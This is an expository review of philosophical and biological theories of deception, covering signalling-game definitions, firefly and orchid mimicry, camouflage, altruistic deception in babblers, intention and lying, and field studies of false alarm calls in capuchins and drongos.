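In these games, all senders in a given state follow the same rule, but real populations often consist of mostly honest senders and a few cheats. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, therefore defines deception relative to how the population uses a signal. A receiver that can't tell individual senders apart responds to a signal according to its average use, and a sender that uses it differently can exploit this.

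According to Fallis and Lewis, McWhirter counts a sender as misusing a signal if the true state is more probable given the signal from this sender than given the same signal from an average sender, and some false state is less probable. Misuse is deception if the sender benefits, and McWhirter measures the benefit in the same way as Skyrms.

Suppose that nine in ten people who say "I am innocent" are innocent, and one particular person says it only when guilty. If listeners knew who was speaking, they would be certain of guilt. Since they know only how people in general use the words, they put the probability of guilt at 0.1.

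Fallis and Lewis object that this makes deception impossible when everyone does it. If all females follow System 1.2, no individual departs from the average, so nobody misuses M1, even when it misleads a male. Their other counterexample is a sender that is more informative than average. Suppose M1 usually changes the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one sender never sends it in state 3. M1 from this sender would justify (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the sender sends M1 in state 1, it meets both conditions for misuse. But M1 still raises the receiver's probability for state 1 from 1/3 to 2/5, so it informs him, though less than it could have.

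The second objection is more serious, because it is hard to see how a sender deceives a receiver by being more careful than everyone else. McWhirter could accept the first objection by saying that a practice common to all senders is simply how they use the signal, much as biologists say that uniformly exaggerated tail streamers aren't dishonest.

### Deception in a fair arrangement

Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well the whole channel serves each of them. By that standard, signals that Skyrms would call deceptive can be part of a fair arrangement.

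He uses the same three-state game, in which the females and males can't both get what they want. In System 1.1, the females get 10 on average and the males about 8.7. The game also has a stable arrangement in which terrestrial females send one signal, amphibious and aquatic females send another, and the males choose dry land or water accordingly. The males then get 10 and the females only about 4.7.

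*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a commentary on Martínez, explains why females can't easily escape this arrangement. An amphibious female that started sending the terrestrial signal would get a payoff of 0, because males would take her to dry land until they learned what she was doing.

Martínez then looks for a compromise. Halfway between the two arrangements, the females would get about 7.3 and the males about 9.3. They can achieve this with three signals, to which males respond by choosing dry land, water or the beach:

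| Female | Land signal | Water signal | Beach signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrestrial | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic | 0% | 100% | 0% |

After the beach signal, the probability is 0.7 that the female is terrestrial and 0.3 that she is amphibious. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability of the true state falls from 0.33 to 0.3. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2, and the male's is 8 instead of 10. Skyrms would have to call this deception. Martínez adds that the signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test, under any of the usual measures of accuracy.

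Yet neither sex seems to be exploiting the other. Both gain a good deal from the arrangement, since without any signals the females would get 4 on average and the males 6.7. Martínez finds it awkward to say that the females manipulate the males, because any manipulation must be offset by an equal amount in the other direction. Males can also manipulate females, by refusing to go to the beach unless the signals are good enough.

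This is a good reason not to treat Skyrms's definition as a test of exploitation, but a weaker reason to deny that the beach signal is deceptive. Equally good poker players break even on average, and their bluffs are still deceptive. A fair arrangement can include misleading acts if the parties take turns benefiting or make up for the loss elsewhere.

The compromise is also unstable. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 10 from the beach signal and only 2 from the water signal, so she would do better by always sending the beach signal. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium of the game reaches any of the fair compromises he considers. A designer could impose such a compromise, but we shouldn't expect to find one among animals that are free to change their signals, unless something else makes them keep to it.

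*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* accepts that a single signal in a shared code can be wrong in some objective sense. It also distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the facts that matter to a receiver's decision from signals shaped to control that decision, a distinction that Martínez's account tends to blur. Most signals between parties with mixed interests are probably shaped by both pressures, and average payoffs alone would not be enough to separate the two.

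### When the victims expect it

Once many female *Photuris* fireflies copy the *Photinus* flash, *Photinus* males that take every such flash for a mate's will do badly, and selection should favour more cautious ones. Suppose every female of either kind answers a passing male with the same flash. The probabilities from the earlier example then change as follows.

| What is in the grass | Before a flash | After a flash, when mimics are very rare | After a flash, when all *Photuris* mimic |
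| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Photinus* female | 0.4 | About 1 | 0.8 |
| *Photuris* female | 0.1 | About 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the flash has doubled the probability of a predator. If a predator is there, the male's probabilities have moved in the right direction, and the flash has only ruled out an empty patch, as in the example of the three cups.

A male may still benefit from approaching. Suppose a mating is worth 1 to him, being eaten is as bad for him as losing ten matings, and a *Photuris* catches one in twenty of the males that approach her. He then loses half a mating on average when he approaches a *Photuris*, so he should respond to flashes as long as fewer than two-thirds of them come from predators. The predators therefore keep catching males, even though the males respond as well as they can to the risk.

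Some evidence suggests that real males allow for the risk. Maquitico and colleagues describe *Photinus* males that seemed hesitant, often exchanging flashes with a *Photuris* female for several minutes from less than a metre away. Some dropped out of the air when she was about to attack. Comparing this with how the males approach their own females would show whether the caution is a response to predators. *Effects of simulated firefly courtships on predatory Photuris fireflies and their prey*, which used artificial lights, found that males of one *Photinus* species didn't appear to use the delay before a flash to identify *Photuris*. If males can't tell *Photuris* flashes from those of their own females, they can only be wary of both.

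In 2017, Fallis and Lewis accepted that the flash stops being deceptive once the population has adjusted to the mimicry. In their view, the predator is then merely sneaky, because she only fails to reveal the whole truth. This is hard to believe, because she still sends the same flash for the same reason, and catches males that would have stayed away had they known what she was.

Skyrms's own definition doesn't have this consequence. The flash doubles the probability that the signaller is a *Photinus* female, from 0.4 to 0.8, when it is not one, so he can still call the flash misleading. But the same part of his test also makes the empty cup misleading. Fallis and Lewis removed that part to avoid this result, and their definition therefore no longer counts the firefly's flash as misleading.

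Fallis and Lewis's conclusion about the firefly also depends on the measure of accuracy, although they say their argument does not. With the numbers in the table, the male's new probabilities are more accurate by the logarithmic rule, because the probability he gives the true state has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. But his Brier score worsens from 1.22 to 1.28, because he puts so much probability on the wrong female. Fallis and Lewis would probably blame the Brier rule, which they have criticised elsewhere because it can give someone a worse score for ruling out a falsehood.

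The puzzle also assumes that predators flash as reliably as mates. Suppose instead that a *Photinus* female answers 90% of the time and a *Photuris* only 30%, because she is often not hunting. After a flash, the probability of a *Photuris* is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.39 ≈ 0.08,

which is lower than the 0.1 before it. The flash then misleads the male by either rule, even if he allows for the exact frequency of predators. Whether this happens in a real forest depends on how often each kind of female answers, which field studies could measure. It wouldn't solve the general problem, though, since a predator that hunted more persistently would then become less deceptive.

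Godfrey-Smith avoids the problem by asking what keeps a signal in use. Some uses of a signal help to maintain it, and others would undermine it if they became more common. *Photinus* males respond to flashes because flashes lead them to females, and they would stop responding if predators became common enough. The predator's use is therefore deceptive on his view, however accurately males assess the risk. Fallis and Lewis object that an amphibious female's M1 in System 1.2 is misleading but wouldn't undermine the signal, since males would still choose the beach if she always sent it. The objection has little force if System 1.2 is a doubtful case of deception.

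They also argue that Godfrey-Smith's test can count an accurate signal as deceptive. If amphibious females in System 1.2 sent M2 more than 8/9 of the time, males would start responding to it by choosing the water. Wider use would therefore change the response, but M2 is accurate when an amphibious female sends it, so sending it can't be deception. This objection is stronger, and suggests that the test needs a further condition about misleading the receiver.

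McWhirter's definition also covers the predator if all the females that give the flash are treated as one population of senders. A flash from an average sender indicates a *Photuris* with a probability of 0.2, whereas a flash from the predator indicates one with certainty. A *Photinus* female also departs from the average, but in the opposite direction. Only the condition about benefit separates the two, because the predator would lose her meal if the male knew what she was, while the *Photinus* female has nothing to lose.

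Other replies give the flash a content that can be false. If its content is only the list of changed probabilities, the flash means "there is a mate or a predator here", which is true whichever of them sends it. Fallis and Lewis changed their approach for this reason in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They now hold that mimicry does mislead the receiver, and they explain how with a new account of a signal's propositional content, or what it represents about the world. They also argue that earlier accounts of content and deception are wrong about certain signals.

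Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, had already suggested how a signal could have false content. In his account, a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where senders use different signals for different states. If *Photinus* and *Photuris* females had different flashes, the *Photinus* flash would indicate a *Photinus* female. That is its content, so the flash is false when a *Photuris* female sends it, even if every male knows that this often happens.

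One difficulty is that such an equilibrium may not exist among the fireflies. A *Photuris* with a flash of her own would attract no *Photinus* males, so she would do better to copy the flash of *Photinus* females. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, report that Birch can then use the equilibrium of the most similar game that has one. They also describe an alternative by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take the content from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have common interests. Male and female *Photinus* both gain if he finds her, so again the flash means that she is there. Artiga and Paternotte place the false content in the receiver's internal state, not in the signal.

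These accounts match intuition about the predator and about the amphibious female in System 1.2, whose M1 would naturally mean "terrestrial" if the types used separate signals. They are less helpful with System 1.1, where terrestrial and amphibious females send M1 equally often and nothing favours one meaning over the other. That may be the right result, since sending M1 doesn't seem to deceive anyone there.

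But they bring back the question of meaning, which Skyrms had hoped to avoid. Searcy and Nowicki never tried to avoid it. Their definition depends on whether the male's response is appropriate, and approaching the flash is appropriate if a *Photinus* female is there and inappropriate if a *Photuris* is. A male that allows for a 20% risk of a *Photuris* still approaches because of the 80% chance of a *Photinus* female, and if the flash does come from a *Photuris*, his approach lets the predator eat him.

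## Camouflage, mimicry and withheld information

A bird that would eat a stick insect mistakes it for a twig and flies on. Most people would call this deception, but the definitions that philosophers tested on fireflies all require a signal, and it isn't clear that the stick insect sends one. Either deception doesn't require a signal, or the word "signal" has to cover much more than communication.

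### Misleading without signalling

Artiga and Paternotte argue that animals and plants often deceive without signals. The sea dragon, an Australian relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed. *Heliconius* caterpillars eat passion flowers, and some of these plants imitate butterfly eggs that are about to hatch, which the adult butterflies avoid. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach it.

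The argument relies on Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal. Applied to the stick insect, it goes as follows:

1. A signal works because receivers have evolved a response to it.
2. Birds have not evolved a response to insects that look like twigs, and the disguise works only as long as they don't respond to the insect as prey.
3. So the disguise is not a signal.
4. The disguise deceives birds.
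5. Therefore deception does not require a signal.

Artiga and Paternotte add that many theories of signalling assume some common interest between sender and receiver, but a bird and its prey have none.

However, the first two premises also imply that the *Photuris* female's flash, which Artiga and Paternotte treat as a signal, is not one, because *Photinus* males evolved to respond to their own females and not to predators. They could reply that she copies a signal, whereas the stick insect copies a twig, which was never a signal. If so, the best examples for their argument are animals that copy twigs, seaweed or corpses. A bolas spider, which attracts male moths by imitating the pheromones of female moths, is a weaker example because it copies a signal.

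The conclusion also depends on how "signal" is defined. If a body shape can count as an action, the stick insect's disguise is probably a signal under both Dawkins and Krebs's definition and Scarantino's, like the anglerfish's lure. Someone who accepts either definition can agree that all these animals deceive and still hold that deception needs a signal.

### Twigs as senders

Fallis and Lewis defend the signal-based view differently. According to Artiga and Paternotte, they treat real twigs as "degenerate senders" with "constant interests". A twig has only one rule, to look like a twig, and nothing the bird does helps or harms it. The stick insect sends the same signal but has a lot to lose. If both twigs and insects count as senders, the disguise can be analysed like any other misleading signal.

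Suppose that one in a hundred twig-shaped objects is an insect, that an insect is worth 50 seconds of ordinary foraging to a bird, and that inspecting an object takes one second. An inspection gains the bird an average of half a second's worth of food, which is less than the time it takes, so the bird should fly on. If three in a hundred were insects, the average gain would be 1.5 seconds' worth, and the bird should start checking twigs. The disguise therefore protects each insect less as insects become more common, even though twigs can't evolve to look different.

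But calling the twig a sender would erase the distinction between signals and cues. Twigs don't look as they do because of any effect on birds. If they are senders anyway, then so are rocks and sand, the mouse that rustles is signalling to the owl after all, and lengthening days are signalling to the plants that flower in response. Artiga and Paternotte mention other ways to keep camouflage within a theory of signals, such as treating it as a limiting case or defining signals very broadly, but these have much the same drawback.

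A signalling game needs only rules and payoffs, so it can describe a bird looking at a twig without implying that the two communicate. But if the game doesn't imply communication, it no longer shows that all deception involves signals.

In *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, Krstić (2023) argues that signal-based analyses can't explain how animals or people deceive without sending a signal. He thinks this can be explained either by treating deception as a kind of manipulation or by using Artiga and Paternotte's functional account. He prefers the functional account because nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation. He thinks signalling models have some value but are unsuitable for a general theory.

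### A trait whose function is to mislead

On the functional account, a state such as looking like a twig is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

1. It has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism.
2. It does cause one.

The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention. The first condition excludes mistakes, such as the vervet's alarm at a stork, because selection didn't favour alarm calls for misinforming anyone. The second reflects how we use the word "deceive", since a stick insect that a bird recognises as an insect has failed to deceive it.

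Camouflage can mislead a predator in several ways. The predator may fail to notice an animal, mistake it for something else, misjudge its outline because of bold patches of colour, or misjudge its speed because of its stripes.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a deceptive trait a function. This is their reply to the objection that such traits don't last long enough to have functions, since victims keep evolving better ways to detect them. Male scorpion flies, for example, give females an insect before mating, and some males get one by imitating a female and taking it from another male. This behaviour hasn't spread to all males and perhaps never could, but it is clearly an adaptation.

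### Why gain and loss drop out

Earlier definitions separated deception from error by requiring that the sender benefit. The functional account doesn't need this condition, because the function already separates them. Artiga and Paternotte also think that conditions about gain and loss misclassify cases.

The victim of deception needn't lose anything. A bird that misses a stick insect may be no worse off if other prey is plentiful. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking him, it was deceptive, even if Nikkie would have gained nothing from another fight.

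The claim that the deceiver needn't gain is bolder. People sometimes tell lies that harm them a little and help someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte found no real case in other animals, but they describe a possible one. A monkey spots a predator that the others can't detect and gives the alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than staying, while the caller draws attention to itself. Selection could favour the call if the listeners were relatives. But the benefit that Searcy and Nowicki require can also go to relatives, so this example is less of a problem for them than it seems.

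Krstić supports dropping the requirement that the deceiver benefit by distinguishing a behaviour's function from its result. His example in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) is the western hognose snake, which first responds to a predator by acting aggressively. If that fails, it convulses, rolls onto its back and lies still with its tongue hanging out. The function of playing dead is to mislead, and the result is that predators leave. The snake gains nothing when it misleads a harmless passer-by, but Krstić still counts this as deception because the behaviour has the same function.

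Gain and loss are still good evidence of deception, because traits usually acquire functions by benefiting the organisms that have them, and misinformed animals usually make worse choices. Biologists who study predators and prey have kept the benefit in their definitions. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, for example, defines deception as transmitting misleading or distorted information to the deceiver's benefit.

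### White lies among babblers

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, proposes the southern pied babbler as a real example of an animal that deceives others for their own good, which would be better evidence than an imaginary one. These birds live in family groups in the Kalahari, and adults make a "purr" call when they bring food to nestlings. By 14 days old, the nestlings associate the call with food and beg when they hear it, especially if they haven't eaten recently. They learn the association faster if researchers play the call each time an adult brings food.

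After the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food. They do this in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the predator.

Birch calls this deception under a definition of his own. A signal S, sent in situation X, is deceptive if and only if:

- S causes the receiver to do B;
- it does so not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other situation, X′, and S raises the probability of X′;
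- the sender sends S in X as part of a strategy;
- selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers do B in X.

For the babblers, X is the presence of a predator, B is approaching the adult, and X′ is the presence of food. The fledgling approaches because doing so has brought it food, and adults probably purr after alarms because this has saved fledglings. The definition doesn't specify who has to receive the payoffs, so it allows deception that benefits the receiver.

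The babblers' deception is altruistic in the biological sense only if calling reduces the caller's lifetime reproduction. A call might attract the predator, but nobody has measured this effect on reproduction. Birch therefore claims only that the deception is cooperative and may sometimes be altruistic.

Whether the purr is deceptive depends on why fledglings respond to it. If selection has favoured fledglings that follow a purring adult away from danger, then the safety they gain helps explain why they approach, and the purr may simply mean "come here". Researchers could test this with well-fed fledglings. If these fledglings ignored the purr after an alarm, this would suggest that fledglings respond to the prospect of food. If they came anyway, the case for deception would be weaker.

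Birch thinks such cases are rare because they require a sender that has learned or evolved the right behaviour for a situation and a receiver that has not. The most likely pairs are adults and their inexperienced young.

### What the victim gets wrong

Birch also objects that the functional account doesn't define a "misinformative state". If the state has to be a false belief, animals without beliefs can't be deceived. If it only has to raise the probability of something untrue, the account has the same trouble with ambiguous signals as Skyrms's definition. A monkey with only one alarm call for two predators would count as deceiving its listeners, even though it is informing them as well as it can. Artiga and Paternotte report that Fallis and Lewis raised a similar objection in 2021.

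Birch's own definition avoids the problem. Listeners respond to the ambiguous call because the response has helped them with both predators, so the call doesn't exploit a response that is useful only in some other situation. Although he sets fixed camouflage aside, his conditions extend naturally to the stick insect. Birds ignore the insect because ignoring twigs saves them time, not because ignoring insects does.

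Artiga and Paternotte respond with their account from *Deception as Mimicry*, which treats deception as a kind of mimicry. This reverses the common view that mimicry is a kind of deception. A trait deceptively mimics a model if its function is to cause, by partially copying the model, the same representational state in the receiver that the model would cause, but with false content. A representational state is an internal state, not necessarily a belief, that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate.

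This requires some way to determine what the state is about. One option they mention appeals to functions again. A state in the bird's brain represents a twig if the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it when a twig is there. A stick insect that triggers the same state causes a false representation. The ambiguous alarm call causes a state that is about either predator, so the state is true whenever either is present.

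*Ophrys* orchids fit the definition well. Their flowers resemble female bees, and males that try to mate with them spread the plant's pollen. The flower's appearance functions to put a male in the state that a female bee would put him in, but no female is there. He doesn't need to compare the flower with a bee or notice the resemblance.

The copy can be rough, as long as it deceives the receiver. The spider-tailed viper lures birds with a tail that only broadly resembles a spider. The model doesn't have to be a particular species, and a caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake without matching any one species.

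Mimicry isn't always deceptive on this account. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one avoids both. Artiga and Paternotte say the resemblance hides which butterfly is present but doesn't cause a false representation. They are right if the bird's state means "bad to eat", but not if it means "monarch". The first reading is more plausible, because the state is useful to the bird for avoiding unpleasant food.

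Requiring a model creates a new difficulty. Stripes that make a predator misjudge an animal's speed give the predator false information, and they count as deceptive on the functional account, but it is hard to say what they copy. They could be said to copy an animal moving at another speed, since models needn't exist, but then almost any misleading trait would have a model. *Deception as Mimicry* excludes patterns that break up an animal's outline because they copy nothing, although Artiga and Paternotte had previously counted such patterns as deceptive. Replacing "misinformative state" with "false representation" in the functional account would answer Birch's objection without excluding these cases.

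Bacteria raise a different problem, since it is doubtful that they represent anything. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition, and that if they don't, what they do only resembles deception. Birch's definition can include bacteria more easily because it refers to behaviour rather than representations.

### Hiding

A bird may see a stick insect and mistake it for a stick, but many animals avoid being noticed at all. A flat-tailed gecko matches the bark it rests on, so a bird looking at the tree may see only bark. Artiga and Paternotte distinguish three effects such a trait can have.

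| Effect on the bird | Example | Is it deception? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes a false representation | It takes a stick insect for a twig | Yes |
| Preserves a false representation | It already represents the tree as empty, and the gecko's colour gives it no reason to change | Yes |
| Leaves it ignorant | It represents nothing about prey on the tree, and fails to notice the gecko | No |

Their earlier definition of deception included a bracketed clause that also counted failing to acquire information. They removed the clause because, if hiding the truth were enough, nearly all mimicry would be deceptive, including that of the monarch and the viceroy.

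The distinction between the last two rows is hard to apply. The gecko behaves the same way in both, and so does a bird that flies past. A bird that searches the trunk and rules it out has arguably represented it as empty, while one that never searched has not. But the gecko's colour has a single evolutionary history, which presumably includes birds of both kinds. It seems more accurate to say that the colour's function is to keep the gecko unseen, and that this sometimes preserves a bird's mistake. On a strict reading of the functional account, the colour might then not be deceptive, because a false representation would be a side effect. Artiga and Paternotte think that little depends on how we classify such cases.

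It is unclear whether transparent animals count as mimics. A predator can see through the wings of the glasswing butterfly *Greta oto*, so it is in the same state as if it were looking at the leaves behind them. This resembles mimicry, but the wings don't copy the leaves, and often only part of a transparent animal's body is transparent. Whether transparency counts as mimicry depends on how much weight we give to the difference between being mistaken for something and not being seen. Even if it does count, it would deceive a predator only if it caused or preserved a false representation, as with the gecko.

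### Keeping quiet about food

Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but sometimes they stay silent, for instance when others are unlikely to discover the food themselves. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception excludes this silence because its first condition requires the receiver to register something, Y, from the sender. Without a call, the companion has normally registered nothing, so it has no Y to respond to as if Y meant X.

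However, silence can be something to register if the listener has reason to expect a call. Artiga and Paternotte note that Skyrms's theory can treat silence as one more signal. Suppose a monkey finds food in a fifth of the trees it enters, and never calls when there is none. If it calls for 90% of its finds, the probability of food after it enters a tree and stays silent is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 0.02.

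A companion that saw it enter should therefore lower its estimate of the probability of food from 0.2 to about 0.02 and look elsewhere. If there is food in the tree, the silence has misled the companion, and the finder may eat alone. The silence now meets all three of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, because looking elsewhere is appropriate if silence means there is no food.

How much a monkey's silence misleads depends on how often other monkeys call, just as the effect of a mouse crossing the leaves silently depends on how often other mice rustle them. If monkeys called for only 10% of their finds, the probability of food after silence would be 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18. If no monkey ever called, silence would leave the others ignorant but would not deceive them.

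Calling a silence deceptive on the functional account also requires showing that it persists because it misleads, since a monkey might stay silent only because its mouth is full.

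## What intention adds to deception

Under a functional definition, a monkey that keeps quiet about food may deceive its companions without any idea of what they believe. With people, we usually also want to know what they intended. If someone directs a traveller to the wrong station, it matters whether they made a mistake or wanted the traveller to miss the train.

Misinformation is deliberate when someone supplies it to move another's probabilities away from what the supplier thinks is true. In the traditional analysis of human deception, one person deceives another by intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The philosophers James Mahon and Thomas Carson each defend a version of this analysis. For Carson, someone who inadvertently causes a false belief has misled another person but not deceived them.

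An attempt to deceive can also fail by accident. Suppose a man tells his guest that there are no more trains tonight. He thinks there is one more, but the railway has cancelled it. The guest ends up with a true belief, so the man has failed to deceive him, though most people would say that he lied.

### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

A lie requires a statement with an accepted meaning. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) uses a signalling game in which some messages have such a meaning, for example "the state is one of these". A message is a lie if the sender believes the actual state isn't among those it names. It is true if the actual state is among them, and the whole truth if it names only that state. Neither the sender's aims nor the receiver's reaction affects whether a message is a lie.

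Deception requires the sender to have some model of the receiver. Sobel defines a message as deceptive if, according to the sender's model, it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another message would have.

Lies don't always deceive. Suppose a plumber always promises to come an hour earlier than he will, and all his customers know it. Every promise is a lie in Sobel's sense, but the customers still know exactly when to expect him. Sobel proves a similar result for games in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff. If such a game has an equilibrium in which the messages make a difference, it has another in which the sender lies and the receiver, who knows the code, acts just as before.

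Many philosophers would say that the plumber isn't lying, because they think lying requires an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave people eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four statements that people most often called lies were the four that the speaker believed were false.

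One can also deceive with a true statement. A boy who has broken a vase might tell his mother, truthfully, that the cat was on the shelf this morning. Deception doesn't even require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs his luggage where people can see him so that they will think he is going on a journey.

### Staged cues

Paul Grice's 1957 article *Meaning* helps explain why the man with the luggage isn't lying. For Grice, to mean something by an act is roughly to intend it to make an audience believe something because they recognise that intention. A man who tells his neighbours "I'm going away" wants them to see that he is trying to inform them, and they believe him partly because they see this.

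Grice contrasts this with someone who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect B. The handkerchief doesn't mean that B is the murderer, even though the person who left it wants the detective to believe that, and the plan works only if the detective doesn't notice this intention. Similarly, the man with the luggage lets his neighbours infer the journey and hides that he wants them to.

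In 1959, the sociologist Erving Goffman drew a related distinction between the expression a person gives, mostly in words, and the expression a person gives off, from which others draw their own conclusions. Cartmill (2023), in *Using the Senses in Animal Communication*, compares this with the difference between signals and cues.

The two distinctions don't quite match, because biologists classify an act by its evolutionary history, while Goffman classifies it by how the person uses it. A scream of terror may be a signal that evolved to affect listeners and still be something the person gives off.

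A staged cue is an act that someone performs so that a receiver will take it for leakage. Under the earlier definitions it isn't really a cue, since the man packs for the effect on his neighbours. But it works only because they respond to it as a cue. Suppose, for illustration, that he travels on 5% of mornings, and that people visibly pack on 80% of the mornings when they travel and 1% of the mornings when they don't. After seeing him pack, a neighbour should put the probability of a journey at

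(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.04 / 0.0495 ≈ 0.81.

The figure of 1% comes from people who aren't trying to impress anyone. If the neighbour knew that this man staged his packing on a fifth of the mornings when he stayed at home, the probability would be only 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. The neighbour may wonder whether to trust someone who tells him something, but he has no such prompt to doubt the packing as long as he thinks he wasn't meant to see it.

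The plover that limps and the mouse that flicks a pebble into an empty patch exploit receivers in the same way. It is much harder to establish whether any animal does this intentionally.

### Mitchell's four levels

Robert Mitchell, whose definition Searcy and Nowicki adapted, sorted animal deception in 1986 by what produces it.

| Level | What produces the deception | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
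| 1 | The animal's body, which it can't change | A butterfly has false eyespots |
| 2 | An inbuilt response to another animal | A hognose snake plays dead in front of a predator |
| 3 | Trial-and-error learning | A dog limps because limping has brought it attention |
| 4 | Some recognition of what the other animal believes | A chimpanzee misleads others so that they won't find its food |

Only the fourth level satisfies the traditional analysis. Yeroen, the chimpanzee who limped when his rival Nikkie was around, could belong to the third or the fourth. He might have learned that Nikkie left him alone when he limped, or he might have wanted Nikkie to think he was still hurt.

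*Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* (Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann, 2014) distinguishes three orders of intentionality. An animal with zero-order intentionality has no intention at all, one with first-order intentionality intends to change what others do, and one with second-order intentionality intends to change what others believe. A monkey that calls to make its rivals leave a tree has a first-order intention. To deceive them in the traditional sense, it would also have to intend to make them believe a predator is there when none is.

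Watching an animal deceive successfully doesn't show whether it understands beliefs or has only learned what works, because the behaviour would often be the same. Better evidence would come from a new situation, where the animal has had no chance to learn. Researchers could also change what the other animal knows while keeping its visible behaviour the same. A deceiver that responds only to behaviour should then act as before.

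### Capuchins that call near bananas

Tufted capuchins give a "hiccup" call when they see wild cats or snakes. In Iguazú National Park in Argentina, they also gave it when there was food to compete for and no predator in sight. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, tested whether the calls helped the callers get the food. He hung wooden platforms from trees, put pieces of banana on one to six of them, and followed individual monkeys from one group until the food was gone. In 321 experiments, he and his assistants made 499 such observations.

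Wheeler counted a call as a deceptive false alarm only if the monkey gave at least two hiccups within three seconds, with no threat in sight. He also excluded calls from monkeys that fled or looked suddenly at the ground, were under attack, or had called within a minute of another monkey's alarm. This left 25 false alarms.

Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25 false alarms. Of the animals Wheeler observed at least 20 times, seven of the eight subordinates gave a false alarm in their first 20 experiments, and none of the four dominants did. Dominant monkeys can push others off a platform, so they have less to gain from calling. Eight callers gave more false alarms when the food was on three platforms or fewer, where dominants could monopolise it more easily, and only two gave more when it was on four or more. The caller was within two metres of a platform with food in 20 of the 25 cases,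 whereas Wheeler would have expected about 11 given where the callers spent their time.

After ten of the calls, at least one neighbour fled, and in seven of these cases the caller probably got more food as a result. Four times it climbed onto a platform that others had just left, and three times it stayed and ate while others jumped off. Contrary to one prediction, the monkeys didn't call more when there were fewer bananas.

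This is good evidence that the calls function to mislead, but Wheeler's design can't rule out a simpler explanation, which he suggests himself, that the monkeys learned to call because it got them food. A monkey might once have called near food, seen the others run and eaten what they left. It could then associate calling with food without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Low-ranking monkeys close to crowded platforms would learn this most easily, because they have the most to gain when others leave.

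Stress could also make low-ranking monkeys call when dominants keep them from food. Wheeler and colleagues tested this in 2010 and 2011 by measuring traces of stress hormones in the monkeys' droppings. The monkeys gave more false alarms in periods with platforms, but their hormone levels were lower in those periods (an average of 627 nanograms per gram, compared with 1,173 in periods without platforms). Levels also weren't significantly higher after experiments in which a monkey gave a false alarm than after those in which it didn't.

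These hormones therefore don't explain the calls, but other emotional mechanisms may contribute. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017), in *Feeling anxious?*, concluded that a capuchin has to be anxious to give a spontaneous false alarm, but that anxiety alone doesn't explain when it calls.

Wheeler and colleagues think that a learned association is the most plausible cognitive explanation, and that an intention to change beliefs is "highly improbable". Even the learned association needs more evidence, because primate calls are largely tied to particular emotions and nobody had shown that capuchins can learn to give alarm calls for a food reward.

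The listeners' behaviour may require more understanding than the callers'. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) reports that capuchins frequently ignore alarms during competition for food. Since false and genuine alarms sound alike, the listeners are probably using the situation to decide whether to respond.

### Drongos that change their calls

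Fork-tailed drongos, black birds of southern Africa, frighten other animals with false alarms and steal the food they drop. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports nearly 850 hours of observations of 64 drongos in the Kalahari, during which the birds made 688 attempts to take food from others. The drongos often copied the alarm call of the species they were trying to rob.

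Flower and colleagues played recorded calls to pied babblers, one of the species that drongos rob. According to BlueSci (2014), the babblers took longer to resume foraging when a drongo's alarm sounded like one of their own. The researchers also played three alarms in sequence. The babblers' response weakened when all three were of the same type, but not when the third was different. Wild drongos exploit this by changing the type of call when they try repeatedly to rob the same species.

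Switching calls partly frees the drongos from the usual limit on cheating, which is that receivers stop responding to a false signal when it becomes common. It also looks like planning, because a drongo that knew the babblers no longer believed a call would have good reason to try another.

However, the drongo could get the same result by repeating a call that has just brought it food and switching when a call fails. Skyrms's learners, which repeat whatever succeeded last time, follow a rule only slightly more demanding than this. The experiments don't exclude such a rule, because the playbacks tested the babblers, not the drongos. The results explain why changing the call works, but a drongo can benefit from changing it without knowing why.

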